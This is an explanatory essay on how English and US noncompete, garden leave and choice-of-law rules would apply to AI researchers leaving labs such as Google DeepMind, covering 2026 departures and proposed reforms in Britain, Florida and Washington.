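Google's defense is valid for the six-month clauses. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically of around six months. In a survey of businesses, six months was the most common length, followed by 12 months. The department thinks courts would accept more than 12 months only in exceptional cases, so DeepMind's longest reported restrictions are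 about as long as an English employer can normally hope to enforce.

But a standard clause can do unusual harm in AI. A researcher who sits out six months may miss a whole generation of models, whereas an insurance executive would probably return to much the same business.

The reports call all of these restrictions noncompetes, though some of the waiting time may be garden leave. The pay suggests this, since English law doesn't require an employer to pay a former employee during a noncompete. The difference matters because English judges treat a restriction during employment differently from one that starts afterwards.

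### When an English court enforces a noncompete

English law starts from a position fairly close to California's. Courts presume that any restraint on a person's trade is unenforceable, and the employer has to prove that its clause is an exception. The Employment Lawyers Association, a group of about 7,400 lawyers who act for employers and employees, wrote *Reform of Non Compete Clauses in Employment Contracts* (2026) in response to the government. The paper explains how an employer can prove that its clause is an exception.

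To enforce a noncompete, the employer must show that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, other confidential information, client relationships or a stable workforce. Wanting less competition is not a legitimate interest. The noncompete must also go no further than is reasonably necessary. If a milder promise, such as one not to approach clients, would protect that interest, the court won't enforce the noncompete.

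If a DeepMind researcher who knows how Gemini is trained has promised not to work on similar models at a competing lab for six months, Google has a good case for enforcing that promise, because she knows valuable secrets and could still take many other jobs. A one-year ban on any work involving AI would probably be unenforceable, because it would prevent her from working in a hospital's research department as well as at OpenAI.

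The court judges a noncompete as of the day the researcher signed it. If it was too harsh for a junior engineer when she signed, her later promotion to lead a secret project does not make it enforceable. A careful employer therefore asks people to sign new terms when it promotes them, and gives them something in return.

A badly drafted noncompete can still bind an employee. In *Tillman v. Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court deleted the words "or interested" from a recruitment consultant's six-month noncompete because they would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in a competitor. The court upheld the rest of the clause.

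English judges enforce noncompetes partly because confidentiality is so hard to police. The Employment Lawyers Association quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who explained in 1977 that it is difficult to separate confidential information from the rest, and to prove a breach when an employee "can carry it away in his head". His solution was a short ban on working for a rival. California's Court of Appeal faced the same difficulty in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, but held that an employer can't keep someone out of a job because of what she remembers. An AI researcher's old lab would find it almost impossible to trace her knowledge of failed experiments, which is therefore a good reason for a noncompete in London but doesn't justify an injunction in San Francisco.

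It is harder to say how long such knowledge stays valuable. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had begun to hold back some sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. A researcher with a 12-month noncompete could argue that, by Google's own estimate, most of her secrets would be stale after half that time. Google could answer that it never publishes its most valuable methods. Her argument still has some force, because the fast pace of AI research, which makes a year away such a setback for her, also makes her knowledge go out of date sooner.

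An employer cannot enforce a noncompete if it has seriously breached the employment contract, for instance by dismissing the employee without the notice it owes. A London board that dismissed its chief executive without notice might therefore free him to join a competitor immediately, while staff who wanted to follow him would still be bound by their contracts.

### How the employer gets to court

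An employer usually starts by sending the employee a letter reminding her of her promise and asking her to confirm that she will keep it. If she refuses, the employer can apply to the High Court for an interim injunction, which lasts until the trial. The judge considers whether there is a serious issue to be tried and whether the balance of convenience favors an order.

The Employment Lawyers Association calls the first of these tests a low hurdle because the employer does not have to show that it would probably win. In its members' experience, a judge who finds a serious issue is more likely than not to grant the injunction. Most noncompetes last three to 12 months, so an injunction granted in the first weeks can cover much of that period, even if the clause is later found to be void.

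Few of these disputes reach trial. Legal costs quickly reach tens of thousands of pounds, and the loser generally pays the winner's costs too, so most employees would rather negotiate a shorter wait than risk a trial they might well win. A star AI researcher faces less financial risk because a wealthy lab can offer to pay her costs. But if the lab handles the offer carelessly, her old employer may sue it for inducing her to break her contract.

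Google would have a much easier case against a departing researcher in London than xAI and Apple had in the cases they brought in California. xAI got an order against Xuechen Li by presenting evidence that he had copied files. In London, Google would need a signed contract and proof that the researcher had known something secret.

### How courts enforce garden leave

Employment in England is not at will. By law, anyone who has been in a job for a month must give at least a week's notice, and professional contracts often require three months or more. During the notice period, the employer can put the employee on garden leave, which may bar her from working for anyone else, whereas a noncompete would only bar her from working for competitors.

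In City AM's *City leaders weigh employment policy alternatives to non-competes*, David Palmer, an employment lawyer in London, recommends garden leave to employers as the best protection they can get, because people "owe you a lot more duties when they're still your employee". An employee on garden leave must remain loyal until her last day, so she can't quietly recruit her team for a competitor.

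The leading case is *Evening Standard v. Henderson* (1987). A production manager at a London newspaper had to give a year's notice but gave only two months because he wanted to join a new rival. The newspaper promised to keep paying him whether or not he came to work. The Court of Appeal could not make him work for the Evening Standard, just as the Lord Chancellor could not make Johanna Wagner sing, but it barred him from working for the rival during his notice period.

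Later judges limited employers' use of garden leave. In *William Hill v. Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to hold a spread-betting dealer to garden leave because his contract didn't clearly allow his employer to send him home. He had a specialist job and needed to practice his skills to keep them. An AI researcher could make the same argument at least as strongly, so a lab in London needs an explicit garden leave clause.

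Even with such a clause, a judge may cut the period short. In *GFI Group v. Eaglestone* (1994), a currency options broker owed 20 weeks' notice, but the court held him to 13. Two of his colleagues had owed four weeks and were already working for the same competitor, so much of the damage had been done. A lab that requires six months' notice from senior researchers and one month from everyone else may struggle to hold the senior researchers for the full six months once their teams have left.

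Walking out before the notice period ends doesn't free an employee to join a competitor. In *Sunrise Brokers v. Rodgers* (2014), a broker stopped coming to work and told his employer he was leaving at once, but the employer refused to treat the contract as over. The Court of Appeal barred him from working for competitors and agreed that Sunrise did not have to pay him, because he was the one refusing to work. A London researcher who left the same way might spend the rest of her notice period at home without a salary, while in California she could start at a competitor the next day and may owe damages at most.

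Employers often combine garden leave with a noncompete and deduct the time spent on leave from the length of the noncompete. If they don't, a court may find the combined period too long and refuse to enforce the noncompete at all.

### Leaving as a team

English courts are harder on team moves than Californian courts. They accept that an employer has a legitimate interest in a stable workforce, so it can enforce an employee's reasonable promise not to recruit former colleagues. In California, it has been doubtful since *AMN Healthcare* whether such a promise is enforceable.

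As in California, employees may look for other jobs, and directors owe the company a stricter duty of loyalty. A senior manager in England who learns that a competitor is planning to take her team may have to report it, even if she is part of the plan. *UBS v. Vestra* (2008) arose after dozens of staff left the bank UBS for a new wealth management firm founded by a former UBS executive. The judge wrote that he could not accept that senior managers were free to keep silent about a planned raid. Some contracts extend this duty to report to anyone who receives an offer from a competitor.

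This rule makes it risky for staff to organize a departure in secret. A head of research who hears on Friday that 50 of her people will resign on Monday must either warn the company or break her contract. If the staff threaten to leave in an open letter to the board, as OpenAI's did, the company already knows and she has nothing to report.

The court can also issue a *springboard injunction*, which takes away an advantage that a competitor has gained unlawfully. If a new employer used secret salary lists or a disloyal manager's help to recruit a team in one month, when honest recruitment would have taken six, the judge may stop it from using the team or hiring more people until the head start is gone. The order can bind people who never signed a noncompete, but the former employer has to prove that somebody acted unlawfully and that the advantage still exists. A springboard injunction is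 no threat to people who resign separately, give proper notice and take nothing.

*Tullett Prebon v. BGC* (2010) shows how these rules work together. Tullett and BGC were competing brokers in London's financial district that acted as go-betweens for banks. A senior executive who had moved from Tullett to BGC set out to recruit whole desks of his former colleagues. The brokers signed contracts to join BGC later, then left Tullett early, claiming that Tullett had treated them so badly that their contracts had ended. If they had been right, their garden leave and noncompetes would have ended too.

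The High Court rejected the claim. It found that the brokers had left because BGC wanted them to, and that BGC and the executive had unlawfully conspired to get them to break their contracts. It upheld the restrictions on the brokers, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2011. BGC was liable for how it had organized the departure. In California, *Reeves v. Hanlon* gives hiring companies more protection, and at-will staff have no fixed term or notice period to breach.

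### The same job under two laws

Suppose two DeepMind researchers do the same work on Gemini, one in Mountain View, California, and one in London. Both accept jobs at Anthropic on March 1. The Californian is an at-will employee and can start the next day. The Londoner has three months' notice and a six-month noncompete, which is reduced by any time she spends on garden leave. She spends her notice period on garden leave, at home on full pay, until June. She may then take any job that doesn't compete with Google, but she can't join Anthropic until September. With a year's noncompete, she couldn't join until the following March.

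The Londoner could also argue that keeping her in London until September protects much less than Google might claim, because her colleague in Mountain View knows the same secrets and has been at Anthropic since the spring. The judge in *Eaglestone* shortened a broker's garden leave for a similar reason. Google would reply that one leak doesn't justify another, and that it is not to blame for California's law. No English court seems to have ruled on this, and much would depend on whether she knew things that her American colleagues didn't.

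### Who left Google in 2026

Several of Google's best-known researchers left in the summer of 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, moved to OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, announced he was joining Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

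| | Where they mainly worked | Left for |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | California | OpenAI |
| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le | California | Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | London for many years | Discovery Loop |
| John Jumper, Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | London | Anthropic |
| David Silver | London | Ineffable Intelligence, his own startup |

These locations are from their careers in general. Nolan does not say where any of them was employed when they resigned, and none of their contracts is public.

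Shazeer's case shows how little a California employer can do to keep a researcher from joining a competitor. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back from his startup, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. He then left for one of Google's closest competitors. Even in California, a noncompete can bind a founder who sells a business, but neither Axios nor Nolan mentions one in his case.

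English law hasn't stopped people from leaving DeepMind in London either. Silver had been there for nearly 13 years when he left to found Ineffable Intelligence, now worth $5.1 billion. The main AlphaFold paper has 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. A noncompete can cover starting a competitor as well as joining one, but founders may lose less by waiting than people who join a competitor, since English law lets them prepare while the clause is in force.

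The announcements don't show how long anyone waited before starting a new job. Jumper said in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, but he could have started there that month or the following year. Google may also have waived his restrictions or never imposed any.

### What the hiring figures can show

Nolan's article, published in Fortune in August 2026, includes data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, so its figures may not include some of the most senior departures. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

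At least 60 percent of the leavers therefore ended up at one of three direct competitors. But the figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, and Zeki's published numbers don't separate London from California, so they can't show whether the noncompetes steer people out of the industry. The total could be the same if the Californians went straight to Anthropic while many Londoners stayed at DeepMind, took other jobs or waited at home.

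In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. The ratio in 2025 was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. This ratio is a poor measure of how freely people can leave, because a young company that doubles its staff every year will have a high ratio whatever the terms of its contracts. Anthropic's headcount in these jobs has grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022, against 27 percent at DeepMind.

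Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of their stock market listings. Some also disliked DeepMind's shift from open-ended research to products. None of these reasons has much to do with employment law. They suggest that demand for DeepMind's staff rose so much that many would have left under any contract.

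DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Restrictive contracts might have contributed to the fall, because a researcher with several offers has a reason to avoid the employer that would take longest to release her. But competitors were also expanding in the region, which would have reduced DeepMind's share anyway.

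To measure the effect of the restrictions, Zeki would have to compare how many people leave each of the two offices in a year, how many of those join competitors, and how many months pass between their last day of work at DeepMind and their first day at the new lab. Public profiles might not show that gap, since someone on garden leave is still employed by DeepMind and may not update her profile until she starts her next job.

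### From a three-month cap to a promise to legislate

British governments have considered restricting noncompetes for ten years without doing it. A consultation that began in 2016 ended in 2018 with a decision not to change the law. Another began in December 2020, and in May 2023 the Conservative government announced that it would limit noncompetes to three months. It rejected a full ban and a rule that employers must pay people during the noncompete period, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The Department for Business and Trade's *Restricting the use of non-compete clauses* (2023) put the cost to businesses at only £1.5 million a year. The government lost power in July 2024 without introducing the cap.

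The Labour government returned to the subject with its working paper in November 2025. The options in the paper would have very different effects on a well-paid researcher with a 12-month noncompete.

| Option | The researcher's noncompete |
|---|---|
| Three-month cap | Three months at most |
| Cap that depends on company size | Three months at a large company, six at a small one, in the department's main example |
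| Full ban | None |
| Ban below a salary threshold | Still 12 months, if she earns more than the threshold |
| Ban below a threshold, and a three-month cap above it | Three months at most |

Banning noncompetes only below a salary threshold would do little for researchers at frontier labs, who earn far more than any likely limit. The department gives £125,140, the income at which Britain's top rate of tax begins, as an example of a higher threshold. It concedes that this option would leave out the skilled workers who matter most for innovation, and says it has heard that noncompetes cause friction in technology and AI.

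A drawback of capping noncompetes at three months is that employees might obey even unreasonable ones, because hardly anyone would go to court over a clause that short.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), Britain's competition regulator, replied in February 2026 that it preferred the last option in the table, which it called a balanced approach. According to the law firm Withers, the CMA described noncompetes as a "blunt" tool and suggested that garden leave, confidentiality agreements and terms for reclaiming payments might restrict job moves less. Stephan (2026), in *A Competition Law Perspective on Why Non-Compete Clauses in Employment Contracts*, calls instead for a complete ban. He points out that competition authorities already treat agreements between employers not to poach each other's staff as a serious offense, while noncompetes in employment contracts generally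 fall outside competition law.

The Employment Lawyers Association told the government that same month that it knew of no British industry pressing for change. By September, AI companies were pressing for it. Inherent, an AI startup, published an open letter titled "Free to Start and Scale". According to Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, 22 founders and executives signed it, including the heads of the voice company ElevenLabs and the video company Synthesia. Former DeepMind employees founded Inherent, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*).

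The signatories asked for a ban on lengthy restrictions after a job ends, and for limits on long notice periods and garden leave. They called labor mobility "a classic collective action problem". A startup that gives up its noncompetes on its own can lose people to competitors immediately, but still has to wait for the people it hires from them. It might be willing to give them up if its competitors had to do the same. The signatories have an interest in these changes because they want to hire from larger companies such as Google, but the changes would also make their own staff easier to hire away.

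Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded within two weeks. On October 9, 2026, he told an audience in Manchester that noncompetes had "gone too far" and that the government would legislate so that they were no longer a barrier to hiring for "our most promising startups and scaling firms". Ingham (2026) notes in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* that he gave neither the scope of the law nor a timetable. Crane (2026) concludes in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a barristers' chambers note published the same day, that the government clearly intends to act but that nobody yet knows what it will do.

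Burnham's wording leaves open whether the law would help only startups to hire. If so, a DeepMind researcher could join Ineffable Intelligence at once but might still have to wait six months to join Meta. It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic would count as a "scaling firm". The change would need an act of Parliament, and the existing rules apply until then.

### The objections from finance

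The strongest opposition comes from the City, where restrictions are often longer than at DeepMind. Portfolio managers at some leading hedge funds must stay out of the market for 18 months to two years after they leave, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*. A hedge fund industry representative told the Financial Times that the government risked "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" to please technology companies.

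TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, argues that confidentiality clauses are no substitute for a noncompete. It says an employer can seldom prove that a former employee passed on a secret, and by the time it can, the competitor already has it. xAI's failure against OpenAI supports this argument, since xAI could not show that any of its code had reached OpenAI. With a noncompete, xAI would not have needed to show this.

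TheCityUK also warns that companies would invest less in research and move jobs abroad if they could not protect the results. It points out that large financial firms mostly avoid California, and that some technology companies have left the state for Texas, Florida or Tennessee. This argument is weak for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic both grew in San Francisco and have raised enormous sums from investors despite the ban. California's success shows that a ban need not drive frontier research away, though it doesn't prove that a ban is good for innovation, because the state has other advantages.

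The Employment Lawyers Association makes a better point about small companies. A startup with one valuable idea has more to fear from a rich competitor than the competitor has to fear from it, and an English court is more likely to uphold a noncompete in a specialized business. The founders who signed Inherent's letter evidently think they would gain more people than they lost. They may be right about their own companies, but a startup that lost its only two experts to Google might disagree.

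### Longer garden leave instead

Even if Parliament bans noncompetes, employers can write longer notice periods into their contracts and keep people at home on full pay during them. The Employment Lawyers Association expects this and warns that employees could become less mobile than they are now. The 2023 plan would have left garden leave alone, and none of the main options in the 2025 paper limits it directly. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that City lawyers had prepared alternatives well before Burnham's speech.

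The government's working paper treats this as a possible benefit, because employees would at least be paid. The pay would help a hairdresser or a teacher, who may be unable to afford three months without wages. An AI researcher can afford to wait, so what matters more to her is the six months of work she misses, which pay can't give back. If Google already pays her while she waits, replacing her noncompete with garden leave of the same length would gain her nothing, and could leave her worse off, since she might no longer be free to spend the time at a university.

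Andrew Czechowski, a lawyer quoted in City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete shake-up*, says that a company which may have to pay for six or 12 months of garden leave will hesitate to hire. If a researcher earns £400,000 a year, six months of garden leave costs her employer £200,000. Google can easily pay that to keep her from a competitor, but a startup with 30 employees probably can't. A ban on noncompetes that still allows garden leave might therefore leave the largest companies with the strongest hold on their staff, which is the opposite of what Burnham promised.

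A judge may refuse to enforce a notice period that is longer than the employer needs, as in *Eaglestone*. An employer that wants a year's notice from its staff will also usually have to promise them a year's notice, which makes dismissing them expensive.

The signatories of Inherent's letter foresaw this problem and asked for limits on notice periods and garden leave as well. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has said the government will look at long notice periods, and Burnham promised options on "the wider use of restrictive practices". If the eventual law covers only noncompetes, a DeepMind researcher who resigns in London may still have to wait out her notice period or garden leave before starting at Anthropic.

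## Florida, Washington State and the limits of moving to California

In the United States, each state decides whether a noncompete binds an employee. Colleagues at the same AI lab can therefore have very different rights, depending on which office they work in. In 2024 a federal agency tried to replace these state rules with a national ban.

### The federal ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, proposed a nationwide ban on noncompetes in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024. Had it taken effect as planned on September 4, 2024, the ban would have stopped employers from signing new noncompetes with anyone and made most existing ones unenforceable, except those of senior executives. An ordinary researcher in Seattle or New York would have been about as free to join a competitor as one in San Francisco.

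Employers and trade groups sued, and three federal judges reached different results that summer, according to the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). A judge in Pennsylvania refused to block the rule, and one in Florida blocked it only for the company that had sued. On August 20, two weeks before the rule was to take effect, a judge in Texas set it aside nationwide in *Ryan v. FTC*. The judge held that the FTC had exceeded its powers and that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious".

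The FTC appealed, but after the presidency changed hands it voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals, so no appeals court decided whether the Texas judge was right. The FTC removed the rule from the federal regulations on February 12, 2026, and now investigates employers one at a time, according to McDermott's *The FTC's strategy on noncompetes* (2026). That probably won't help AI researchers much. *How Florida's CHOICE Act Reshaped Non-Compete Enforcement* (2026), by the Florida law firm Jimerson Birr, notes that the FTC has concentrated on broad clauses that cover large numbers of lower-paid workers.

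### Florida's four years

Florida moved in the opposite direction with its CHOICE Act, which became law in July 2025 without the governor's signature. The act covers people, other than health care practitioners, whose salary is more than twice the average wage in the relevant Florida county (more than $140,000 if the average is $70,000). Bonuses and commissions don't count, but nearly any AI researcher would qualify on base salary alone.

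The act lets an employer sign a noncompete, a garden leave agreement or both with an employee, each lasting up to four years. Under a garden leave agreement, the employee no longer has to work after the first 90 days of the notice period, and the employer can shorten that period by giving her 30 days' warning. If the employer uses both agreements, it must deduct the days she doesn't work during the notice period from the length of the noncompete. Jimerson Birr puts the longest combined restraint at about four years and 90 days.

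In return, the employer must give her the agreement at least seven days before the offer expires and tell her in writing that she may consult a lawyer. She must also acknowledge in writing that she has received, or will receive, confidential information or customer relationships. An agreement that skips one of these steps falls under Florida's older law, which makes the employer prove that the restriction is reasonably necessary.

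Suppose a researcher at a Miami lab signs a four-year noncompete and then accepts a job at Anthropic. Under the Florida Senate's *Covered noncompete agreements* (2025), if the lab applies to a court, the judge "must preliminarily enjoin" her from working for anyone else. The judge must also bar Anthropic from hiring her if the lab asks. The act omits the questions an English judge would ask before granting such an order.

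She can get the order lifted only with clear and convincing evidence that isn't confidential. She could try to prove that she won't do similar work or use the lab's secrets, that Anthropic isn't in a similar business, or that the lab hasn't paid what it promised her for signing. A researcher moving between frontier labs could hardly prove the first two.

Four years is a long time in AI. Someone who began a four-year noncompete when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not have been free to join a competitor until November 2026.

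Jimerson Birr had found no reported decision on the act by August 2026, so it is still unclear how judges will apply it. Federal judges might not grant the injunction automatically, because they have their own rules for injunctions. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) calls it a "knotty question" whether they must follow a state's presumption instead. Mondaq's *Florida's CHOICE Act* therefore predicts that employers will prefer Florida's own courts and that defendants will try to move their cases to federal court.

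If the act works as written, it would give a board a much stronger legal position than OpenAI's had in November 2023. The board could ask a judge to bar Microsoft from hiring staff who had signed, without having to show that anyone had taken a file. But the judge still couldn't make the staff come back to work.

Keeping 700 people on garden leave at $400,000 each would also cost a lab $280 million a year, and if it stopped paying, the employees could ask the court to lift the order. A lab that depended on Microsoft for cash, as OpenAI did, might have to ask Microsoft to fund leave meant to stop its staff from moving there. A noncompete would avoid this cost, because the act doesn't require the employer to pay a salary during the noncompete period.

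### Washington's ban from 2027

Washington State matters to AI because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. Since 2020 it has banned noncompetes for workers who earn less than a threshold, which is $126,858.83 for employees in 2026. For workers who earn more, courts presume that a noncompete longer than 18 months is unreasonable, so an employer can still bind a well-paid researcher for a year or more.

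Washington State's nearly complete ban on noncompetes, which the governor signed on March 23, 2026, takes effect on June 30, 2027. According to Akin's *Washington State Enacts Near-Total Ban on Non-Compete Agreements*, the legislature had concluded that its earlier reforms "did not go far enough" and that noncompetes held down wages and mobility even for high earners. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) points out that the ban also covers terms that take money or benefits away from people who join a competitor. A lab in Seattle therefore could not cancel a researcher's shares for joining a rival.

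Washington's ban applies to both old and new contracts, but not to lawsuits that employers file before the ban takes effect. Suppose a Seattle researcher with a twelve-month noncompete resigns in January 2027. If her employer doesn't sue, the clause becomes void on June 30 and she can join a competitor six months early. If it sues in May, the old law governs the case and she may have to wait until January 2028.

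Vanham and Gordon's argument about the OpenAI revolt depended on California being the only major tech center with a noncompete ban, but from next summer it will no longer be the only one.

### An executive moves to Los Angeles

A researcher whose state enforces noncompetes might hope to escape hers by taking a job in California. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Massachusetts-based sports-betting company DraftKings, tried this in early 2024 when he left for the California subsidiary of its competitor Fanatics. He had signed a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. He lived in New Jersey, had worked mainly from there and New York, and was moving to California for the new job.

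DraftKings sued Hermalyn in federal court in Massachusetts. In April 2024 the judge barred him from competing with DraftKings anywhere in the United States for a year, and in September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the order in *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024). Under Massachusetts law, Hermalyn could escape the contract's choice of law only by showing that enforcing it would violate a fundamental policy of California, that California had a "materially greater interest" in the dispute, and that California law would have applied if the contract had not specified which law governed. The appeals court held that he had failed to show a materially greater interest, so it did not decide the other two points.

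Hermalyn relied on *Oxford Global Resources v. Hernandez* (2018), where Massachusetts's top court applied California law to a contract that chose Massachusetts law. But Hernandez had lived and worked in California throughout. Hermalyn had never worked for DraftKings there, had traveled to Massachusetts for work at least 25 times in two and a half years, and was likely to cause DraftKings losses in Massachusetts.

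The judges also gave weight to a 2018 Massachusetts law. The state's legislators had considered a ban modeled on California's, but after years of debate they chose a compromise that generally limits noncompetes to one year and protects lower-level workers. Both states had chosen their policies deliberately, and the judges saw no reason to think California's interest was materially greater. A Florida employer could make the same argument, since Florida's legislature also chose its policy deliberately, but a four-year restraint is much harder to call a compromise.

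Hermalyn asked the court to at least exempt California from the order. The court refused because online sports betting is illegal in California, so the customers he dealt with from Los Angeles would be in other states. An AI researcher in San Francisco would also have trouble arguing that her work affected only California, because AI labs sell to customers everywhere and the model she trains competes with her old lab's model for customers in Boston as much as in California.

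Hermalyn sued DraftKings in California before it sued him. But according to Sheppard Mullin's *Calif. Out Of State Noncompete Ban Faces Several Hurdles*, that case moved to federal court and back twice, and a court in Massachusetts enforced his noncompete before he got a ruling on it in California. Filing first in California therefore does little for an employee if a court elsewhere rules sooner.

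### When the move works

A California court might well have decided Hermalyn's case differently. In *Application Group v. Hunter Group* (1998), a California company had recruited an employee from a competitor in Maryland. She lived there, had signed a noncompete under Maryland law and had never visited California. The California Court of Appeal still applied California law, because the new job was in California and California companies have an interest in recruiting nationwide.

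Since 2024, Section 16600.5 has made void noncompetes unenforceable wherever the parties signed them. It was supposed to strengthen that position, but it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The First Circuit noted that even the committee that drafted the 2024 laws had conceded that they "cannot dictate to courts outside of" California's jurisdiction.

Even in a California court, an employee needs real ties to the state to escape a noncompete. Eric Poer, a consultant, had moved from California to Nevada in 2019 and worked from home. When he left FTI Consulting for a competitor, FTI demanded about $3 million under his twelve-month noncompete, and he sued in California. His business cards gave San Francisco as his office, and he estimated that 80 to 90 percent of his work was for Californian clients. But he had recorded more than 95 percent of his hours outside the state, and his new employer was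 based in Georgia. In late 2024, in *Poer v. FTI Consulting, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied Maryland law, as his contract required, and refused to block the noncompete. The judge thought section 16600.5 implicitly applied only to employers based in California.

Lisa Carrandi was in a better position because she had moved to California before she resigned. She had signed a noncompete with NetRoadshow in Georgia, and after the move she left to join a competitor. NetRoadshow sued her in Georgia, and she countersued under section 16600.5. In August 2025 a federal appeals court revived her claim, according to Foley & Lardner's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application*. The judges held that the contract's choice of Georgia law covered only disputes about the contract, while her claim rested on a statute.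 They left the lower court to decide which state's law applied. That court had already refused to enforce the noncompete because it was too broad.

An employer that chooses California law for its contracts may also be held liable under it. BioSkryb, a biotechnology company in North Carolina, sued its co-founder Jason West for breaking promises not to solicit its employees or customers. His contracts named California law. In June 2026 a North Carolina court found BioSkryb liable to West under section 16600.5 for trying to enforce those promises, according to Seyfarth's *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026). West had traveled to California for work at least 25 times, as many trips as Hermalyn had made to Massachusetts.

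A researcher who wants to leave a New York lab for one in San Francisco would therefore do best to transfer first to her employer's California office, if it has one, and resign some time later. If she instead resigns in New York and flies to San Francisco the next day, her case will look much more like Hermalyn's.

### Who chooses the court

Because the result depends so much on which judge decides, employers write *forum clauses* into their contracts to name the courts that must hear any dispute. California Labor Code section 925 limits this practice. It lets an employee who primarily lives and works in California void a term that would make her litigate a California dispute elsewhere or give up the protection of California law. The term must have been a condition of her job, and she must have signed, changed or extended the contract after January 1, 2017.

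Section 925 doesn't help everyone who works for a California lab. Quinn Emanuel's *Key Employee Mobility Issue Survives California Supreme Court Review* (2025) identifies two groups it leaves out: people who have just moved to California but signed their contracts elsewhere, and people who have been hired by a California employer but haven't moved yet. The firm represented Hermalyn, who would have needed this protection.

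Employees also lose the section's protection if their own lawyers negotiated the terms on courts and governing law. If the lawyer negotiating a star researcher's $20 million package also agrees to New York law and New York courts, the researcher may lose protection that a junior engineer with a standard contract keeps. She would then have to persuade a judge that California's general policy against noncompetes overrides the clause.

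She might succeed, but the law is unsettled. In *EpicentRx v. Superior Court* (2025), a shareholder dispute, the California Supreme Court held that forum clauses are normally valid and that a person resisting one must show that it violates a strong public policy. The state's noncompete ban seems to be such a policy. But the code that contains section 16600, unlike the Labor Code, has no express rule against waiving its protections, and the court has not decided how much that matters.

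New York courts may be less sympathetic. In 2025 four Oregon employees of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan left for a California competitor, Alliant. Their contracts barred them from soliciting Marsh's clients and named New York law and courts. One of them sued first in Oregon, but a judge there sent his case to New York, as Foley & Lardner's *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law* recounts. The New York judge enforced the restrictions against all four, although Oregon law would probably have voided them. The order also bound Alliant, partly because it had taken on one of Marsh's clients in New York. A San Francisco lab that recruits in Manhattan could also be sued in New York.

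### A walkout across several offices

Several San Francisco labs have offices in Seattle and New York, and many engineers work remotely. Suppose one of these labs used the strictest noncompete each state allowed, and its staff then threatened to leave for a competitor in San Francisco.

| Where the researcher works | Her noncompete | Could she start at once? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, on a standard contract | Void | Yes |
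| San Francisco, but her lawyer agreed to New York law and courts | Void in California, perhaps not in New York | Uncertain |
| Seattle, before June 30, 2027 | Enforceable if reasonable, usually for up to 18 months | Probably not |
| Seattle, from June 30, 2027 | Void | Yes |
| New York | Enforceable if reasonable | Probably not |
| Florida, under the CHOICE Act | Enforceable for up to four years | No, unless a judge lifts the order |

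New York's legislature considered a noncompete ban but ended its 2026 session without passing one, according to Cunningham (2026) in *Remote workers, noncompetes and the new choice-of-law battlefield*. Noncompetes there must still be reasonable, protect a legitimate interest of the employer and not be too hard on the employee or the public.

A lab based in San Francisco would take a legal risk by enforcing noncompetes outside California. Even on the narrow reading in *Poer*, section 16600.5 applies to employers based in California, so a researcher in New York could argue that her lab had broken California law by trying to enforce her noncompete. But she might have to make that argument in a New York court. When a Tennessee employee sued his Californian employer in California under the section, a judge transferred the case to Tennessee, according to Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's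 New Non-Compete Law*.

The board would gain little even if courts enforced all these clauses. If 700 of a lab's 1,000 researchers worked in San Francisco, 150 in Seattle and 150 in New York, the board could delay at most 300 of them, and only 150 after next June. The 700 in San Francisco could start at the competitor immediately. The others could still resign, or stay at the lab and wait to see whether it survived.

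Office location would matter more if a team were hard to replace. If everyone who understood the lab's training software worked in New York, the competitor would have to do without them for a while, but the lab would also be without them if they had already resigned.

### Moving the lab

A board that wanted more protection could move the company to Florida. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025) suggests that the CHOICE Act may encourage businesses to relocate there. OpenAI would find the move harder than most companies would, because it promised the California Attorney General, with qualifications, that it would keep its headquarters in California.

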